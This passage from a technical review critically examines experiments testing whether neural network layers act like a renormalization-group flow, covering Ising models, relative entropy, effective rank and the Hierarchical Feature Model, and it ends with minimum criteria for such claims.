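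The rule of thumb is doubtful. Near the critical point, halving the lattice doubles the distance from T_c, not the temperature, so a system exactly at T_c should stay there and a colder one should get colder. The network did worse by this stricter standard. Spins at T_c and at a temperature of 2 both led to high temperatures in the second and third hidden layers, so the temperature moved in the wrong direction for the colder spins.

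### Relative entropy across layers

To see whether RG and neural networks might share a curve, Erdmenger and colleagues calculated the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the starting distribution and the distribution after each RG step or layer. In one- and two-dimensional Ising models, the relative entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value for stronger couplings. In two dimensions they had to approximate the RG step, and above the critical coupling the approximation failed, giving negative values that relative entropy cannot have.

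They then did the same for tanh networks with random initial weights: 30 layers of 784 units on MNIST, and 15 layers of 1,024 units on greyscale images from CIFAR-10. They treated the distribution of each layer's values as normal. The relative entropy again rose and levelled off, approximately following

a(1 − b^x)

where x is the depth. For the MNIST network with a weight variance of 1.5, a was 0.34 and b was 0.68, so the curve completed 98% of its rise within ten layers.

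The agreement in shape is weak evidence, because many processes that settle down produce such a curve. The curve also had the same shape before and after training, so the shape does not come from anything the network learned. The shape did not visibly change at the critical point between the ordered and chaotic phases, although that point strongly affects how deep a network one can train. As the weight variance increased from 1.5 to 3.5, the height of the plateau also changed inconsistently, rising from 0.34 to 0.52 on MNIST but falling from 0.60 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

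Erdmenger and colleagues gave every layer in these networks the same width because the relative entropy could fall, and even become negative, when layers narrowed. They had corrected for the shrinking number of spins in the Ising calculation, but the same correction was too complicated for a network. They conclude that following the flow of information requires finer measures.

### Effective rank and memory

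A more ambitious test changes the scale of the structure in the data and checks whether the network responds. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained networks on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The correlation length of such a chain is

ξ = −1/ln|λ₂|

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Correlations shrink by a factor of e every ξ tokens. One chain had a short memory, with ξ = 1.2, and the other a long one, with ξ = 6.7. If the network works like RG, it should discard short-range structure and keep long-range structure.

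Each network had six residual blocks with 64 units. It had no attention, so it processed every token separately. It was trained to predict the 15% of tokens that were masked.

The main measure was effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the states spread out. To calculate it, one puts the states in a matrix, one per row, and finds its singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly the states extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, the effective rank is

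exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 2 if two directions have equal shares, and 1.38 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Everett's effective rank, described earlier, applies the same idea to a network's derivatives instead of its states.

For the short-memory chain, training produced a steep fall with depth:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
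| After training | 14.4 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

After training, the effective rank was 8.4 times lower at the last layer than at the first. For the long-memory chain, it stayed between about 8 and 11 across the layers, with no overall fall. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards only the irrelevant details, as the renormalisation group does.

They also found that averaging the states of all 64 tokens in a sequence before calculating the rank misleadingly made the long-memory network appear to compress 6.5-fold. They think this happens because a slow chain stays on a few tokens for a long time, so the averages for different sequences fall into a few clusters. If they had relied on the averaged states alone, they would have concluded that both networks compress strongly. Averaging over tokens before measuring merging in a language model carries the same risk.

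### Why the design cannot test the effect of memory

The reported contrast is in the direction that RG predicts, but this network could not respond to a chain's memory. It had no attention and no information about position, so a token's state at each layer depended only on which of the 16 possible tokens it was, not on the tokens before it. The 4,096 positions used for the measurement therefore had at most 16 different states at any layer.

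The training objective makes the problem worse. It covered only masked positions, where the input was all zeros, so the network had to make the same prediction at each one. The best such prediction was the overall frequency of each token. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge this and say that the ranks cannot measure the use of context, yet they attribute the difference in rank to the correlation length. They measured the rank on unmasked tokens, whose outputs never affected the loss, so any compression of those states was a side effect of learning to respond to zeros.

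Memory cannot matter here, as a different pair of chains shows. Suppose a chain repeats its current token with probability a and otherwise draws a new one according to fixed frequencies. Raising a from 0.44 to 0.86 increases ξ from 1.2 to 6.6 without changing how often each token occurs. If a network treats every position separately, the training problem is the same for both chains, apart from random variation between batches, so the network should compress both equally.

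The chains in the experiment differed in their token frequencies as well as their memory. The short-memory chain used all the tokens about equally, while the long-memory chain favoured a few. This difference in frequencies alone changed the effective rank at layer 0, which was 14.4 for one chain and 11.2 for the other. Haggi-Mani and Rish call this gap a genuine confound. The difference in frequencies also changed what each network had to learn to predict.

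Two other details fit poorly with the RG reading. The short-memory network came close to its lowest possible loss very early, but the rank at layer 3 stayed near 8 until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then collapsed. The collapse was therefore not needed to solve the task. Training also should not have changed layer 0, because masked inputs of zero give its weights no gradient. The reported fall from 16.0 to 14.4 there suggests that the description of the experiment is incomplete.

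The effective rank can be low even when inputs have not merged. Sixteen points on a line through the origin have an effective rank of 1 and can all be far apart. The formula also uses the states without subtracting their average. For example, 16 equally common tokens might have states of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other. If a layer adds the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to all of them, to each state, the distances between states stay the same, but the effective rank falls from 16 to about 3.8. Subtracting the average first and reporting distances between tokens would avoid this confusion.

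Haggi-Mani and Rish also measured how much each layer rearranged the states relative to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the long-memory network, the change was 0.56 between layers 1 and 2, at most 0.004 for each of the three steps between layers 2 and 5, and 0.38 between layers 5 and 6. They interpret the small changes in the middle layers as a fixed point. However, an RG fixed point is a description that stays the same under a step that removes detail. A residual block that adds almost nothing to its input leaves any state almost unchanged without removing detail, so it is not evidence of a fixed point.

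They propose a follow-up using networks with 6, 12 and 24 layers and correlation lengths ξ from 1 to 30, to test the prediction that the depth at which the rank collapses grows in proportion to ξ. The test would require a network that can combine information from different tokens, and chains with matching token frequencies.

### Broader data as the rescaling step

Most comparisons between layers and RG lack a rescaling step. In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues propose that training on broader data can serve as one. The paper comes from Marsili's group and builds on the work on resolution and relevance. They argue that depth removes detail, while a wider range of data forces the network to use its limited capacity for more general distinctions, just as a map of fixed size has to leave out side streets when it covers a whole country.

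The theory describes a layer by the probabilities of its states, each a string of n binary features ordered from the most general to the most detailed. One transformation, called zooming out, has three steps:

1. Add a new general feature at the front, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The string 101 becomes 0101 or 1101.
2. With probability α, replace the whole string with zeros. This is the featureless state, which stands for a typical object.
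3. Drop the last and most detailed feature, so that 0101 becomes 010.

α takes the value that keeps the resolution, H[s], unchanged by the three steps. The first step broadens the domain, and the third is the coarse-graining. Without the second, repeating the other two would make every string equally likely.

One can find the fixed point by following a single string through many repetitions. If step 2 last reset it to zeros j repetitions ago, its first j features are random and the rest are 0. The probability of this is α(1 − α)^j, whatever the string was at the start, so the distribution forgets where it began. Let m_s be the position of the last 1 in string s, with m_s = 0 if there is none. A string can appear only if at least m_s repetitions have passed since its last reset. With unlimited features, its probability is then proportional to

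((1 − α)/2)^(m_s)

Writing this as exp(−g·m_s), with g = −ln((1 − α)/2), gives the Hierarchical Feature Model. For a finite number n of features, the fixed point of zooming out is the distribution of the first n features in a model with infinitely many. The n-feature model is the fixed point of the reverse transformation, zooming in, which selects the objects that have the most general feature and adds a new detailed feature.

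The table shows the model for three features and g = 1.

| Level of detail m_s | Strings | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 010, 110 | 0.074 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 0.027 | 0.108 |

Each further level has twice as many strings, but each string's probability is multiplied by e^(−g). At g = ln 2 (about 0.69), these effects cancel, so every level from 1 upwards is equally likely and the model follows Zipf's law. At this value, the model also has the highest possible relevance for its resolution.

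The proof that this transformation has a unique fixed point assumes that new features are random and independent, and that a reset clears all the features at once. Only experiments can show whether adding a layer or more data changes a real network as the transformation describes.

### Experiments on depth and breadth

Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained the ten-layer deep belief network of Song and colleagues on increasingly varied images. One series began with shifted and rotated copies of the digit 2, then added the other digits, clothing, letters and finally small photographs. For layers 5 to 9, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed distribution of states and the best-fitting Hierarchical Feature Model, and divided it by the number of units.

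This distance generally fell as both depth and breadth increased. But at a fixed depth, adding data first brought the states closer to the model and then moved them further away. The theory describes an approach that continues indefinitely, so these results only partly support it. The researchers suggest that the networks' limited capacity explains the reversal. In one series, adding the photographs made the states collapse so badly that the researchers left the result out.

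In the deep belief network, the effect of depth is hard to separate from that of width, because the layers narrow from 30 units to 10 over this range. A second experiment avoided this problem by using autoencoders with one to seven hidden layers before a code that always had 12 binary features. The distance from the predicted fixed point fell with both depth and the breadth of the data. With six layers and the broadest data, the ten most common codes were the same as the ten most probable strings of the fixed point.

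The fitting procedure makes these distances hard to interpret on their own. A network's units have no natural order, so the researchers searched for the order that best matched the model. Twelve units can be ordered in about 479 million ways, and choosing a good order reduces the distance for almost any distribution. The researchers also swapped 0 and 1 where necessary to make the most common state all zeros. Fitting untrained networks in the same way would show how much of the agreement comes from the fitting procedure.

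The fitted value of g approached ln 2 as depth and breadth increased. At that value the predicted fixed point is a uniform distribution, but Orientale Caputo and colleagues note that the actual distribution of codes was very different from uniform. The order of the most common codes therefore matches the theory better than the fitted probabilities do.

Like relevance, the theory concerns only how often each state occurs, so even a perfect match would leave open which inputs merge.

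### RG over data and training time

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies RG to learning curves, which show how a network's error falls as its training set grows, rather than to the network's layers. It aims to identify which departures from a simple, solvable theory still matter for large datasets. Success would help to predict errors, but would not show that successive layers coarse-grain their inputs.

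Work on grokking studies coarse-graining over training time instead of depth. De Mello Koch and Ghosh describe coarse-graining at one layer as its weights change. This can occur separately from merging with depth. A random network in the ordered phase brings inputs together with depth before any training, and a layer can lose information during training even if later layers merge nothing further.

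Anyone who claims that a network "renormalises" should therefore specify which variable changes from step to step. It could be depth, the amount of data, the breadth of the data or training time, and evidence for renormalisation along one of these is not evidence for it along another.

### Scale-aware interpretability

In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed scale-aware interpretability, a programme that applies RG to interpreting neural networks. Interpretability methods usually describe a network by a limited set of features and treat the rest of its activity as noise. The programme is meant to track how detailed features combine into broader ones and to bound how much the discarded details can affect the output.

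To be useful for safety, the limit on how much the discarded details can change the output has to hold in the worst case. Suppose the details change a model's score for refusing a request by 0.01 on average, but by 2 for one rare prompt. A description that leaves them out could be accurate on average and still be wrong about that prompt, where the error matters most. If one could prove that the change never exceeds 0.1, the details could not reverse a refusal made with a margin of 0.5.

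So far, this is a research agenda that draws together existing theory, and a guarantee of this kind for a trained language model is still a goal. The programme needs a reliable way to decide which details one can ignore, even if layers do not follow the same flow as a magnet. RG is one source of methods for this.

### The minimum evidence for an RG claim

A convincing claim that a network performs RG needs at least four things:

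- a defined scale, such as the distance between spins or the correlation length of a sequence, that each step changes by a known amount
- a measured flow, meaning quantities such as couplings that one can follow from step to step
- a fixed point of a step that really does remove detail
- a prediction that could fail, including its sign and preferably its size.

The table applies these to the tests in this section.

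| Test | Scale | Measured flow | Fixed point | Prediction and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Iso and colleagues) | None, because the number of spins stays the same | Temperature | Near T_c, but controls without lattice information give the same result | Movement away from T_c; the opposite happened |
| Stacked machines (*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*) | Assumed from the number of units | Temperature | Not established | Steady growth in temperature; it jumped once and stopped |
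| Relative entropy (Erdmenger and colleagues) | Depth only | Relative entropy | A plateau | A rise to a plateau; also found without training |
| Effective rank (Haggi-Mani and Rish) | Correlation length of the data, but not of each layer | Effective rank | Layers that change little | Less compression with longer memory; observed, but the network could not use memory |
| Depth and breadth (Orientale Caputo and colleagues) | Breadth of the data, without a numerical measure | Distance from the predicted distribution | Hierarchical Feature Model | Approach with depth and breadth; clear in autoencoders, partial in deep belief networks |

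An Ising experiment could meet all four conditions. A researcher would train a stack of layers on spin configurations sampled just above and just below T_c, with each layer halving the length of the lattice. They would estimate the couplings from the correlations in each layer, without a trained thermometer. If the layers perform RG, the distance from T_c should keep its sign and roughly double at each layer, from 0.05 to 0.1 and then to 0.2. Untrained networks and networks trained on mean-field data should not show this pattern under the same analysis.
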